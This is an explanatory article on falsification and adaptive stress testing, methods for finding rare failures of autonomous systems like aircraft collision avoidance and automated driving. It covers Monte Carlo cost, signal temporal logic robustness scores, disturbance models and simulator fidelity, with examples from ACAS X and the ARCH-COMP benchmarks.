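# Falsification and adaptive stress testing: searching for rare failures of autonomous systems

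## Three tasks of failure search, and why random testing falls short

Falsification and adaptive stress testing are methods for finding the rare situations in which an autonomous system fails. Engineers run the system in a simulator, and an algorithm sets the wind, the sensor errors or the behavior of nearby traffic to cause a failure. The main applications are aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving, where failures kill people and mature designs seldom fail. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a current rate of about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet transports. Such collisions are too rare for engineers to test a new system by waiting for one to happen.

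The methods developed in separate fields. Falsification comes from testing hybrid systems, such as automatic gearboxes, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Structural reliability engineers created rare-event simulation to estimate risks such as the chance that an earthquake will bring down a building. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) reviews that work. Aviation researchers contributed statistical models of how aircraft meet in the air. Since the 1980s, they have fitted these models to radar data to test the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry today. Aviation was also among the first fields to use adaptive stress testing.

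Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) brought these strands under one set of definitions in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The other synthesis is a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, due from MIT Press on 10 November 2026. According to Penguin Random House's description, it covers falsification and failure probability first, then formal methods, explainability and the monitoring of systems in operation.

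### A system, an environment and a failure

Suppose two aircraft are converging at nearly the same altitude. Each has a collision avoidance system that tracks the other aircraft and, when the two come dangerously close, issues the pilot an advisory to climb, descend or level off. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) simulated such encounters to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to replace TCAS.

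The collision avoidance software is the system under test, and everything around it, including the pilots and the motion of the aircraft, is the environment. The simulation runs for at most 50 one-second steps. In each step, the sensors measure the other aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude, the software may issue an advisory, the pilots work their controls, and the simulator computes where the aircraft go next. A run counts as a failure if it ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The test uses NMACs instead of collisions because checking for an NMAC does not require the shapes of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

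A disturbance is anything uncertain that the tester may set, such as what the pilots do before an advisory reaches them. In other studies the disturbances are gusts, sensor noise, or the movements of pedestrians and other cars. A path is one complete run, with its sequence of states and disturbances. The disturbance model is the probability distribution that disturbances are assumed to follow in real operation. For aircraft encounters, researchers fitted such a model to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Where data are lacking, as with new types of aircraft, they rely on expert judgment.

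If the starting state is fixed and the disturbances are the only source of randomness in the simulation, the likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. When disturbances vary continuously, as turn rates do, the product is a probability density, which can rank paths against one another but is not a probability. For example, Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one path to an NMAC, which does not mean that NMACs happen once in 10¹⁸ encounters.

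Lee and colleagues received the ACAS X prototype as compiled software and could not read its internal state, so they treated it as a black box, feeding in disturbances and observing the output. Most methods in this field do the same, either because a system's owner will not disclose how it works or because the system is too complex to reason about.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

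Let x stand for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and d(x) for the likelihood that the disturbance model gives it. Corso and colleagues define three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x whose path violates the stated requirement. Such an x is a counterexample.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x whose paths violate the requirement, find the one with the largest d(x). Adaptive stress testing is a method for this task.
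- Failure probability estimation: compute p, the chance that an x drawn at random from the disturbance model leads to a violation. This is the sum of d(x) over every violating x, or the integral if x is continuous.

Falsification needs only limits on the disturbances, not a model of them. The other two tasks depend entirely on a disturbance model, so an error in the model directly affects their results.

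A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a flight lasts twenty seconds, and each second has a gust with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A path is then a string of twenty entries, each either gust or calm. System A fails if all of the first five seconds have gusts. System B fails if at least six of the twenty seconds have gusts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
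| A possible counterexample | twenty gusts | twenty gusts |
| Most likely failing path | five gusts, then calm | any six gusts, otherwise calm |
| Probability of that path | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Failure probability | 0.00001 | 0.011 |

Twenty gusts in a row is a correct answer to the falsification task for both systems, though its probability is 10⁻²⁰, too low to expect it ever to occur in flight. System A's most likely failure is nine times as probable as system B's, yet system B fails more than a thousand times as often. Any of the 38,760 ways to place six gusts in twenty seconds makes system B fail, and their small probabilities add up.

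The choice of task depends on what the tester wants to know. A counterexample can expose an unsuspected fault, which may be enough for a designer early in development. But Lee and colleagues argue that in many domains a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car could swerve into the lane too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. The designer learns nothing from this case, so Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure instead.

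That answer doesn't show how many other failures there are. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) criticize falsification methods, among which they include adaptive stress testing, because they tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Regulators deciding whether to accept a system need the failure probability p, or at least a bound on it. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed a single algorithm to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate p.

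### What direct Monte Carlo costs

The obvious procedure, direct Monte Carlo, is to draw disturbances from the disturbance model, run the simulator, and count failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate of p is k/n, which is correct on average. Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of this estimate depends only on p and n, not on how many disturbances a path contains or how irregular the set of failing paths is. Most of the more sophisticated methods lack this advantage.

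Random testing can take too many runs to find a rare failure. If each run fails with probability p, it takes 1/p runs on average to reach the first failure, or a million runs when p is one in a million. The lecture *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "curse of rarity". The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so even a million runs at that failure rate have a 37 percent chance of finding none.

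A usable estimate takes many failures. The number of failures in n runs has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error of the estimate:

√((1 − p) / (np))

For small p this is very nearly 1/√(np), so an error of 10 percent requires np = 100. The tester therefore has to see about a hundred failures, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs, or a little over three years of computing at one run per second. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

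Katz and colleagues say that reliably estimating an NMAC probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions of simulated encounters, and Delecki and colleagues give a similar figure. By the formula, these figures are low. A billion runs would produce one failure on average, with a relative error of 100 percent, and reducing the error to 10 percent would take a hundred billion runs.

With far too few samples, direct Monte Carlo estimates the probability of a rare failure as either zero or much too high. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) runs 30 independent batches of 4,000 samples on a structural engineering problem where the true failure probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. About 97 percent of the batches contain no failures, so they estimate the risk as zero. The average of 0.033 failures per batch implies that one batch contained one failure,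 which would make its estimate 1 in 4,000, about seventeen times too high.

Direct Monte Carlo works when the simulator is fast and failures are not too rare. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of ACAS X with TCAS on about 75 million simulated encounters, which put the probability of an NMAC at 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X and 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS. If every encounter carried equal weight, those rates correspond to roughly 27,000 and 33,000 NMACs, enough to bring the relative error of each estimate well under 1 percent. The difference between the systems, about 17 percent, is then far too large to be chance.

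Lee and colleagues also compared direct Monte Carlo with guided search, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. They took 100 starting positions for a pair of aircraft and let only the pilots' commands vary. The guided search was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its runs on the sequences of disturbances that have looked promising so far. It found more NMACs as the time allowance grew. Direct Monte Carlo found none at any allowance they tried. (The rates from the 75 million encounters do not carry over to this test, in which the starting positions were fixed, the sensors had no noise and the pilots obeyed every advisory after a set delay.)

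In the main experiment, the guided search ran for 2,000 iterations from each of the 100 starting positions and reached an NMAC from 18 of them. This 18 percent success rate measures how well the search works on these encounters, not the failure probability p, because the search favors disturbances that lead toward failure. Estimating p from such runs requires correcting for that bias, which importance sampling does.

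### Search and proof

Formal verification analyzes a mathematical model of the system and its environment without sampling. An algorithm either checks every state the model can reach or proves that the requirement always holds. Success rules out failure on every path of the model, including paths too improbable for any search to find. If an automated theorem prover finds no proof, the requirement may or may not hold. Some verification methods, including probabilistic model checking, can produce a counterexample when the requirement does not hold.

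The obstacle is the number of possible paths. The toy flight above has only one yes-or-no disturbance per second, yet it allows about a million paths, and a 50-second version would allow about 10¹⁵. Algorithms can prune many of these, but a realistic encounter has several continuous disturbances at once. Users of formal methods therefore tend to simplify the model or verify one part of the system at a time.

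Researchers compressed the large tables of numbers inside ACAS X into small neural networks, which Katz and colleagues describe as one of the first applications of neural network verification. A verification tool can check, for example, that such a network always advises an upward maneuver when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions of parameters to be generally too large for these techniques, which leaves black-box testing.

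A proof also holds only for the model and under its assumptions, whereas a black-box search can run the actual flight software in a simulator as detailed as the tester's resources allow. The simulator is itself a model, so both approaches depend on how well a model matches the world. Unlike a proof, the search is incomplete. It can disprove a requirement of the form "this bad event never happens" with a single counterexample, which anyone can confirm by replaying the run, but it cannot prove that the requirement holds, however many runs finish without a failure.

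Of the 100 searches in the main ACAS X experiment, 82 ended without an NMAC. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether no NMAC was reachable from those starting positions or whether the algorithm missed one. Random runs that find no failure at least yield a statistical bound on p, whereas a guided search that finds none gives no comparably direct bound. Corso and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if no failure turns up after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, which leaves open how much exploration is adequate. An article for the Stanford AI Lab that presents their survey lists, among the problems still to be solved, how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has turned up.

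## Writing the safety requirement as a score

In the ACAS X experiments, a failure was a single event, the NMAC, and two distances were enough to check for it. Many requirements are more complicated. A limit may apply only for a stated time, an event may have a deadline, or a rule may apply only after some trigger. The engineer has to write the requirement precisely enough for a program to check it on every path.

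A program that returns only pass or fail can recognize a counterexample but doesn't help a search find one. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 for 30 seconds. One run peaks at 60 and another at 119. Both pass, so until a run fails, the search has no basis for favoring inputs like those of the second run. Deadlines raise the same problem. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that a yes/no answer is the same whether an event misses its deadline by a moment, misses it by a long time or never happens.

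In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a number called the robustness. They define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. If a signal satisfies the requirement, its robustness is the distance to the nearest signal that violates it. If a signal violates the requirement, its robustness is minus the distance to the nearest signal that satisfies it.

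Nobody can compare a signal with every other possible signal, so Fainekos and Pappas compute an estimate from the formula itself. The estimate never overstates the margin but can understate it. For example, every speed satisfies the requirement "speed is below 60 or above 50", so the true margin is infinite, yet at a speed of 55 the computed score is only 5. Fainekos and Pappas used metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler extended the score to signal temporal logic (STL), which falsification tools now commonly use.

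### The rules of signal temporal logic

The smallest STL requirement is an atom, an inequality that is true or false at a given moment, such as "speed is at most 120". Engineers build larger requirements from atoms with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that refer to a window of time.

| Requirement | It holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | the inequality is true now | the margin, 120 − speed |
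| not A | A fails | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| always A | A holds throughout the window | the lowest robustness of A in the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some moment in the window | the highest robustness of A in the window |
| A until B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds up to then | for each moment, the smaller of B's robustness then and A's lowest robustness before then; the largest of these |

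"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the scores for "not A" and "B". A positive score means the path satisfies the requirement, a negative score means the path violates it, and a score of zero is inconclusive.

The rule for "until" is the hardest to follow without numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) gives the example of a signal x with values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The requirement is that x stays at or above 0 until, at some time between 4 and 9 seconds, it is below 10. At 5 seconds x is 11, so "below 10" fails by 1 and the score is −1. At 7 seconds "below 10" holds by 12, but the lowest earlier value of x was 3, so the score is 3, the smaller of the two. The signal's overall score is the larger of −1 and 3, so it passes with a score of 3.

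The field's usual example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. It is a benchmark model in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. The search sets the throttle and brake, and the model returns vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. Requirement AT1 is that vehicle speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that window.

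*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares two inputs. The first applies full throttle for about 17 seconds and less afterwards. Speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, for a score of about +0.4. The second applies full throttle throughout, and speed reaches 120.2, for a score of about −0.2. The negative score makes the second input a counterexample. The first input's small positive score makes it a good place to search from. Falsification then becomes a minimization problem in which the search changes the input to lower the score and stops when the score turns negative.

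Robustness is a distance in the system's output, here in units of speed, not a probability. If a search finds no failures and its lowest score is 15, the result therefore puts no bound on the probability of failure.

### One signal can hide another

The requirement AT6a, as Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, state it, is that if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, then vehicle speed stays below 35 for the first 4. A counterexample has to keep the engine below 3,000 and still get the car to 35 within 4 seconds. Suppose that in one run engine speed peaks at 3,400 and vehicle speed at 30. The engine condition fails by 400 and the speed limit holds by 5, so the robustness is

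max(400, 5) = 400.

If the car reaches 34 with the same engine speed, the run is closer to a counterexample but still scores 400. Vehicle speed affects the score only once peak engine speed falls to about 3,005. By then the search may have settled on throttle inputs too gentle for the car to reach 35 in time.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem. It can arise even when both quantities have the same unit. To avoid an NMAC, two aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 6,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is max(5,500, 50) = 5,500, so a small change in altitude does not change it.

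The obvious fix is to normalize each margin by dividing it by a typical size for its signal. Dividing by the limits in AT6a turns the engine-speed margin of 400 into 0.13 and the vehicle-speed margin of 5 into 0.14, so vehicle speed now sets the score. However, the result depends on the divisor. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which the speed margin is a comfortable 45, but dividing it by a range wide enough for engine speed as well gives about 0.02, which looks like a near-failure. The paper instead divides by the range of one part of the requirement, chosen according to the scores in that run.

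Zhang and colleagues tested how much scale matters by changing the unit of vehicle speed. The requirement was that vehicle speed stay below about 135 and engine speed below 4,780. They multiplied the vehicle speed signal and its limit by the same factor, so the same inputs were counterexamples at every scale. Breach, an established falsification tool, minimized the standard score. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts, averaged over five slightly different speed limits.

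| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

A factor of 10 gives the two signals similar sizes, as simple normalization would, but it nearly eliminated Breach's successes. The score of an "and" is the smaller of its two margins. With the speed margin ten times larger, the engine margin was often smaller, so Breach used its budget searching for engine speeds above 4,780, which this model cannot reach.

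In each round, Zhang and colleagues' method picks one half of the requirement and tries to violate only that half, so it never compares the two margins. It favors the half whose score has fallen by the larger fraction so far, and a fraction does not depend on units. It also returns now and then to the half it has tried less, in case the early results were misleading.

The competition tool ForeSee takes a related approach. As Khandait and colleagues describe it, the score keeps the numerical robustness of one part of the requirement and counts the other parts only as pass or fail. A tree search over the formula chooses which part to score. If ForeSee scores the engine condition of AT6a, then once a run reaches 35 within 4 seconds, the score is the amount by which engine speed exceeds 3,000, and the search can work on that alone. Until a run reaches 35 in that time, the score is infinite and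 offers no guidance. Zhang and colleagues' treatment of "or" has a similar weakness, because it assumes that violating either half alone is easy.

### Flat scores and single moments

Some requirements have no useful margin. Under the AT5 requirements, whenever the car shifts into a given gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. The car is either in the gear or not, so the search has only a pass-or-fail score to work with. A run that holds the gear for 2.6 seconds scores the same as one that holds it for 20.

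ATheNA, another competition tool, lets engineers add a hand-written score and choose its weight. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, its developers gave the automatic STL score no weight. Their first-gear score rewards inputs whose first three throttle settings are close to 35, 0 and 50 percent, with as much braking as possible. They wrote these scores after reverse-engineering the models, which a tester with a true black box could not do.

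Donzé and Maler proposed a more general remedy, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. A gear held for 2.6 seconds then has a margin of 0.1 seconds. It also separates signals that meet a deadline comfortably from those that barely meet it. If a signal must be positive at some point in a window, the ordinary score depends only on its peak, even if the signal turns positive so late that a slight delay would cause a violation. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) builds timing into the score by adding operators that average over time.

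Averaging also helps with "always", whose standard score comes from the worst moment of a run. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) applies an averaged score to the transmission model, with limits of 4,000 on engine speed and 100 on vehicle speed. The averaged score reflects the whole violation, which helps a designer who wants to know how badly the system can perform as well as whether it can fail. Each evaluation took 0.41 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 for the standard score.

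Two recent tools give the search more information than one number per run. CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, rewards a reinforcement learner at every step according to how much the system's behavior at that step contributes to a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues keep the standard score but have a language model propose the inputs. The model receives each signal's name and values over time, and the moment that determined the score.

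Koll and colleagues changed the score for a different reason, to let a designer and an outside testing company compute robustness together without revealing the path or the requirement to each other. Comparisons are much slower than additions under the cryptography, so they replaced some of the maxima and minima with averages. They first set negative margins to zero, so that the average for an "or" is zero only if both halves are zero. They kept the minimum for "and", because an average could be positive when one half fails. Averaging the two scores in the AT6a example gives 202.5, and raising vehicle speed from 30 to 34 lowers it to 200.5, so both signals now affect the score, though engine speed still dominates.

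All violations score zero under this scheme, so it cannot rank failures by severity. Koll and colleagues compared it with the standard score on four models with three requirements each, running 100 searches per combination, and found no significant difference in how often the searches succeeded. But they chose requirements that searches using the standard score already falsified in 55 to 90 percent of attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging helps where the standard score fails.

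### Passes that mean little

A path can satisfy an if-then requirement vacuously, meaning that the "if" part never came true. Any run in which engine speed reaches 3,000 satisfies AT6a, whatever the car does in its first 4 seconds, and the 400 in the example measures only how far the run was from meeting the "if" condition. A fuel-control requirement in the same competition, AFC27, applies only after the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or back, within 0.05 seconds. A search whose inputs never jump like that will find no violations because it never tests the requirement.

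This risk is common because, according to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements pair a trigger with a countermeasure. They cite earlier methods that deal with vacuity directly but require extra declarations from the engineer. A tester who reports that a search found no failures should at least report how many of its runs set off the trigger.

Violations can also occur between time samples, because a simulator records signals only at separate moments, while the requirement usually covers the time in between too. According to Fainekos and Pappas, the samples are enough if they are dense enough for the time windows in the formula and the signal cannot move further between samples than the computed robustness. Suppose the car's speed can change by at most 10 per second. With samples one second apart, speed could rise 5 above two neighboring samples and fall back unseen, so a score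 of 0.4 on AT1 would not rule out a violation. With samples 0.01 seconds apart, the competition's step, speed could rise by only 0.05, so the same score would rule one out.

With "eventually", sparse samples can produce false violations instead, because the required event may happen between two of them. Khandait and colleagues report that their validation did not confirm some counterexamples from the competition tool FalCAuN, because the tool checks requirements at discrete steps. Small differences in how "until" is defined can also change the score. In Koll and colleagues' example, x must stay at or above 0 before the chosen moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' definition includes the chosen moment, which brings in the value −2 and changes the score from 3 to −1. If x moves continuously, both definitions give 3, because x passes through values between 3 and 7 on its way down from 11.

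### Harms that the requirement leaves out

The first AT1 input passes with a score of 0.4, but it takes the car over 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes. The requirement does not cover speeds after the window, although if that speed is dangerous within the window, it is just as dangerous at second 21.

The competition's requirement for an F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is only that altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. A run that clears the ground by one foot satisfies it, though the low score would show how close the aircraft came. A run in which the recovery maneuver is too violent for the pilot to survive also satisfies it, and the score would not reveal the problem because the formula doesn't include acceleration. Similarly, a collision avoidance system that prevented every NMAC by sending pilots a stream of needless advisories would satisfy the NMAC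 criterion.

A search can find only the failures that someone has defined, however many runs it makes. Engineers can add requirements as they think of more harms. For example, AT6abc combines AT6a with two more speed limits, 50 within 8 seconds and 65 within 20 seconds. But each requirement joined by "and" adds another margin that can hide the others, and the list still covers only harms that someone has thought of. If a search finds no violation of the F-16 requirement, that is evidence only about whether the aircraft hits the ground in the first 15 seconds, not about other ways of losing the aircraft or its pilot.

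## Choosing the simulator and what the search may vary

The requirement determines what counts as a failure. Three other choices determine which failures a search can find: which inputs the algorithm may set, what probability the disturbance model gives them, and how closely the simulator matches the real system. Engineers make these choices before the first run, and a search that finds no failures is evidence only about the cases those choices allow.

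### From signals to a list of numbers

The transmission model takes a throttle signal between 0 and 100 and a brake signal between 0 and 325. A run lasts 33 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so a search that chose both values at every step would have 6,600 numbers to set. Testers usually let the search set each signal at only a few moments, called control points, and pick a rule for filling in the values between them. With 7 control points for the throttle and 3 for the brake, an input is a list of ten numbers, each within its signal's range, so the search takes place in a ten-dimensional box.

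Counterexamples to AT1, the speed limit of 120 for 20 seconds, occupy a small corner of that box, because the car needs nearly full throttle for the whole 20 seconds to exceed the limit. Suppose each throttle value lasts 5 seconds and each brake value 11. The first four throttle values then have to be close to 100 and the first two brake values close to 0. If "close" means within 5 percent of the range, a random draw succeeds with probability 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. Khandait and colleagues report that random testing made ten attempts at AT1 in the 2026 competition, with up to 1,500 runs each, and never found a counterexample. An engineer who capped the throttle at 90, thinking that nobody drives at full throttle for 20 seconds, would probably remove the failure from the box.

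Control points rule out some inputs entirely. A brake value that lasts 11 seconds cannot represent a one-second tap on the pedal, so the search will miss any failure that needs one. The rule for filling in between points can also exclude inputs. For example, a throttle jump of more than 31 degrees within 0.05 seconds triggers the fuel-control requirement AFC27. In that benchmark, the angle ranges from 0 to 61.2 degrees and takes a new value every 5 seconds. If it moved in a straight line between values, it could change by at most 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds, so no input would trigger the requirement and every run would pass vacuously. The competition's fixed format avoids this by holding each value constant and then jumping to the next.

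The competition tests most requirements twice, once with signal shapes that each team chooses and once with this fixed format. Changing the shape can matter more than changing the algorithm:

| Requirement | Method | Successes with chosen shapes | Successes with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Bayesian optimization (ConBO-LS) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| AT5, first gear | random testing | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
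| AT5, first gear | ARIsTEO | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Five cars keep their distance | ATheNA | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The best format depends on the requirement. On the first-gear requirement, random testing needed 923 runs for its one success with chosen shapes, but about 20 runs per success with fixed steps. On the second-gear version, it needed about 4 runs with chosen shapes and 74 with fixed steps.

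Some benchmarks leave the search very little to vary. In the F-16 ground-avoidance model, the search sets only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. Roll lies between 36 and 51 degrees and pitch between 63 and 72 degrees nose-down, and nothing disturbs the aircraft afterwards. If a search found no crash, the result would apply only to steep, banked dives without gusts.

### Where the probabilities come from

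MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted the disturbance model for US aircraft encounters to data from more than 120 radars. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, describes such models as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network stores a table for each variable, giving its probabilities given the values of a few other variables. One table might give the probability of each turn rate at a given altitude and speed. The simulator builds an encounter by drawing an altitude, then a speed, then a turn rate.

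A search that uses such a model has the same limits as the model. The Lincoln Laboratory model covers encounters between aircraft with transponders (radio devices that reply to radar), which many gliders and ultralights lack. An older model allowed each aircraft only one maneuver per dimension, so a search using it could not produce an encounter in which a pilot levels off and then starts climbing again. There were too few radar observations of drones to fit a model. Stroeve writes that the developers of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, used models of crewed aircraft instead.

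Models also go out of date. The documentation page *em overview* states that, as of October 2019, small drones were assumed to fly independently of the aircraft they meet because no traffic service for drones was in wide use. It adds that such a service could make the two flight paths depend on each other. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS was designed with assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s, and that it became prone to needless alerts as traffic grew.

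For automated driving, testers draw scenarios from crash reports and from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving normally. Normal driving includes very few crashes, so the recordings contain the least data on the situations that a failure search targets. Some teams train traffic generators on these recordings, and the generators have the same gap.

### Few data in the tail

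Suppose a sudden maneuver appears 3 times in 10,000 recorded encounters, for an estimated probability of 0.0003. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.0009, so the true probability could be nearly three times the estimate. If the maneuver never appears in the 10,000 encounters, a table built from raw counts gives it probability zero, and a search that draws its disturbances from that table will never try it, even though the true probability could be as high as about 0.0003.

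These errors multiply along a path. If a failure needs five independent disturbances and each is three times as likely as modeled, the path's modeled probability is too low by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. A path modeled at one in a billion would have a true probability of about one in four million. The error can also change which failure looks most likely. A second path, correctly modeled at one in 100 million, would rank above the first, although the first is really about 24 times as probable.

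The five errors would partly cancel if they were unrelated, since some would be too high and others too low. But when they share a cause, such as recordings made mostly in good weather, they are all in the same direction.

Assuming independence can cause a larger error than misestimating any single probability. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next. Toy system A, which fails if all of the first five seconds have gusts, had a failure probability of 0.00001 because its gusts were independent. Real gusts tend to last. Suppose gusts still fill a tenth of all seconds, but each gust has an even chance of continuing into the next second. The failure probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625, which is 625 times higher, even though gusts are just as frequent.

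### Disturbances that nobody included

A model assigns zero probability to any disturbance it leaves out. Stroeve argues that tests of collision avoidance systems have varied encounter geometry thoroughly but largely neglected sensor errors and differences between pilots. Analysts typically simulate each encounter once, with perfect sensors and a standard pilot who reacts to the first advisory after 5 seconds. To allow for altimeter errors, they add a random error to the miss distance after the simulation.

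This shortcut fails when an error changes the advisories. In one of Stroeve's encounters, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot obeys ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. Without sensor errors, the system first advises that pilot to keep descending, then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. In some runs with sensor errors, it instead advises the pilot to descend faster, which results in an NMAC. The combined altimeter error has a standard deviation of 76 feet, so adding it afterwards would almost never reduce 1,376 feet to less than 100, a change of about 17 standard deviations.

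Stroeve compared the two procedures on sets of 50,000 encounters. Simulating the altimeter errors raised the estimated NMAC probability by 63 percent for ACAS Xa and 5.6 percent for TCAS in encounters where aircraft turn horizontally, but made no difference for straight flight. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to tests that used the shortcut, but did not test this explanation. The study did not weight encounters by how often they occur, so the percentages do not apply to the risk in real traffic.

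Pilots' responses usually mattered more than sensors. In another encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded in the standard way and 450 feet apart when one of them did nothing. When that pilot responded slowly, the response came just as the system reversed its advice, and an NMAC occurred. A test that allowed pilots only to obey on time or ignore the advisory would have missed this NMAC.

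### Cheap simulators and detailed ones

A detailed simulator may take hours for a single run, which rules out a search of thousands of runs. One solution is to search a fast approximation, called a surrogate, and use the detailed simulator only to check the results. The competition tool ARIsTEO, for example, runs the detailed model once, fits a simple mathematical model to the inputs and outputs, and searches the fitted model for failures. It then replays each failure on the detailed model. If the failure does not recur, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the surrogate and searches again.

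Replaying removes false alarms, but it cannot recover failures that the surrogate never showed. With chosen signal shapes, random testing on the full transmission model found violations of AT6b and AT6c in all ten attempts, while ARIsTEO found none. The methods differ in more than the surrogate, so the surrogate may not be the only cause. On AFC27, the surrogate helped greatly. Random testing never found a violation, while ARIsTEO reported one in every attempt after about six simulations. The competition's checker rejected those inputs, but only because rounding in the results file had raised a throttle value to a forbidden limit.

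The same two errors arise between a detailed simulator and the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls them false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, and false confidence, which comes from real failures that the simulator does not reproduce. Engineers can expose a false alarm by repeating the test with a real vehicle. False confidence is harder to discover because there is no simulated failure to repeat.

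### Simulated tests repeated with real vehicles

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated tests from simulation on a real track in California. Their car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. The search could vary only when the dummy started, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it hesitated. The dummy always moved in a straight line at 1 meter per second, so the search could not include a pedestrian who ran or turned back. The researchers had wanted to start the dummy when the car came within a set distance, but the track equipment could not do that, so they used a time delay.

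A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on a track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but had unsafe neighbors in the box, and two that were safe and had only safe neighbors. They ran the two unsafe tests eight times in total, and five of those runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. They ran the five safe tests fifteen times in total, and fourteen of those runs were safe.

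The simulator was clearly informative, but fifteen runs are too few to show that its predictions of safety are reliable. Even if the runs were independent, one unsafe run in fifteen would be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in three. The robustness score also gave little warning of the unsafe run. In simulation the car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two tests chosen as clearly safe, yet on the track it came within 1.94 meters. Two more runs of the same test were safe, at about 6 meters. The only warning was that some similar tests were unsafe, which suggests checking the results of similar inputs as well as a run's own score.

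Some of this variation came from the driving software. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same test five times, the car took a slightly different path each time, although the simulator was deterministic. One safe run therefore does not show that an input is safe. On the track, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs, so researchers can check only a tiny part of a search this way.

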